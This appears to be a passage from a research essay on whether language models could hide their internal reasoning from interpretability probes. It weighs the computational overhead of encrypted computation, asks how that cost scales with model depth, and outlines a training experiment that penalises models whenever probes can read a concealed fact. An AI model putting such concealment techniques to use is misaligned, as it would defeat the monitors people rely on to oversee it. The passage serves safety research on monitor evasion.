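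Almost all of this overhead is extra computation. This kind of encryption allows only additions and multiplications, so Fan and colleagues replaced several of the model's functions with polynomial approximations. On unencrypted text, these approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 12.67 to 12.79. A server can take longer to do the extra computation, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, so encrypting its own reasoning would leave it less computation for the reasoning itself.

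The polynomials give an idea of how much less. They require a total of 1,290 successive levels of multiplication across the model's 32 layers, or about 40 per layer. If a 40-layer network could perform one level of encrypted multiplication in each layer, its whole depth would be just enough to compute the nonlinear functions of a single ordinary layer.

Another technique, secure multi-party computation, splits data into fragments that reveal nothing on their own, much as the two-number code does, and sends them to different servers. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* (2026) reports that this method can take over 60 seconds to produce a result that normally takes less than a second. But Fan and colleagues identify communication between the participants as a main source of overhead in such systems, and a single network would avoid most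 of it.

These figures may overstate the overhead a model would need. The systems have to protect everything about a prompt against skilled cryptographers, whereas a model might need to hide only one fact from the probes that people actually build. A much weaker code with less overhead could be enough for that. Still, the figures suggest that a model is unlikely to carry out most of its reasoning under strong encryption.

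### Whether the cost would shrink

Hiding a secret of a given size should be easier for larger models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers doing substantial new work stays about the same as models grow. If half the layers are underused, an 80-layer model has 40 spare layers and a 40-layer model has 20. Hiding five steps takes ten extra layers in either model, which is half of the smaller model's spare layers but a quarter of the larger model's. A wider model would also have room for larger lookups.

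If a model hides all of its reasoning and each step takes three layers instead of one, a model that would otherwise use its full depth loses two-thirds of its steps, however deep it is. Developers also give larger models harder tasks, which may need more hidden steps. Depth has grown more slowly than the number of parameters, so any benefit from extra layers would also come slowly.

The effect of training is less clear. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding information more efficiently. The same study of effective depth found no significant increase in models trained to reason, so that training had not put the spare layers to use. Training that rewarded both task performance and concealment would be more relevant. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, more fine-tuning data improved ciphered reasoning, but only slowly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which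 models struggled to evade a monitor of their written reasoning while still doing tasks that required it, but they expect that fine-tuning a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually succeed.

A fair test would need a hard task that the model cannot do without the hidden fact. Researchers could first teach a model a number from 1 to 100 for each of 5,000 fictional people. Each prompt would then name one person and give a starting value and a list of operations that all depend on that person's number. The model would have to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Researchers could make the task harder by lengthening the list. They would then change the number inside the model and check that its answer changed to match.

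The fact should have many possible values. If it were yes or no, the model could openly compute the answer for each case and decode the secret only once, at the end, however long the list was.

One copy of the model would train on the task alone, and another would also be penalised whenever a monitor could read the number. A third copy would be penalised for revealing a fact the task didn't need, to measure how much any such penalty lowers performance. The monitors would be linear and nonlinear probes at every layer, including the internal units of the MLPs. The researchers would keep refitting the probes on labelled activations from the current model and test them on people absent from the probes' training data, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising names. After training, newly fitted probes would also have to fail, because a small drop in performance means little if the number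 is still readable.

The researchers would then compare the longest lists that each copy could handle with, say, 50% accuracy, and repeat the experiment on several sizes of the same model. Suppose a small model managed 12 operations openly and 4 while hiding the number, a loss of two-thirds. If a larger one managed 24 openly and 20 while hiding it, the loss would be only one-sixth, so concealment would reduce performance proportionally less as models grow. If the larger one managed only 8 while hiding the number, the loss would still be two-thirds.
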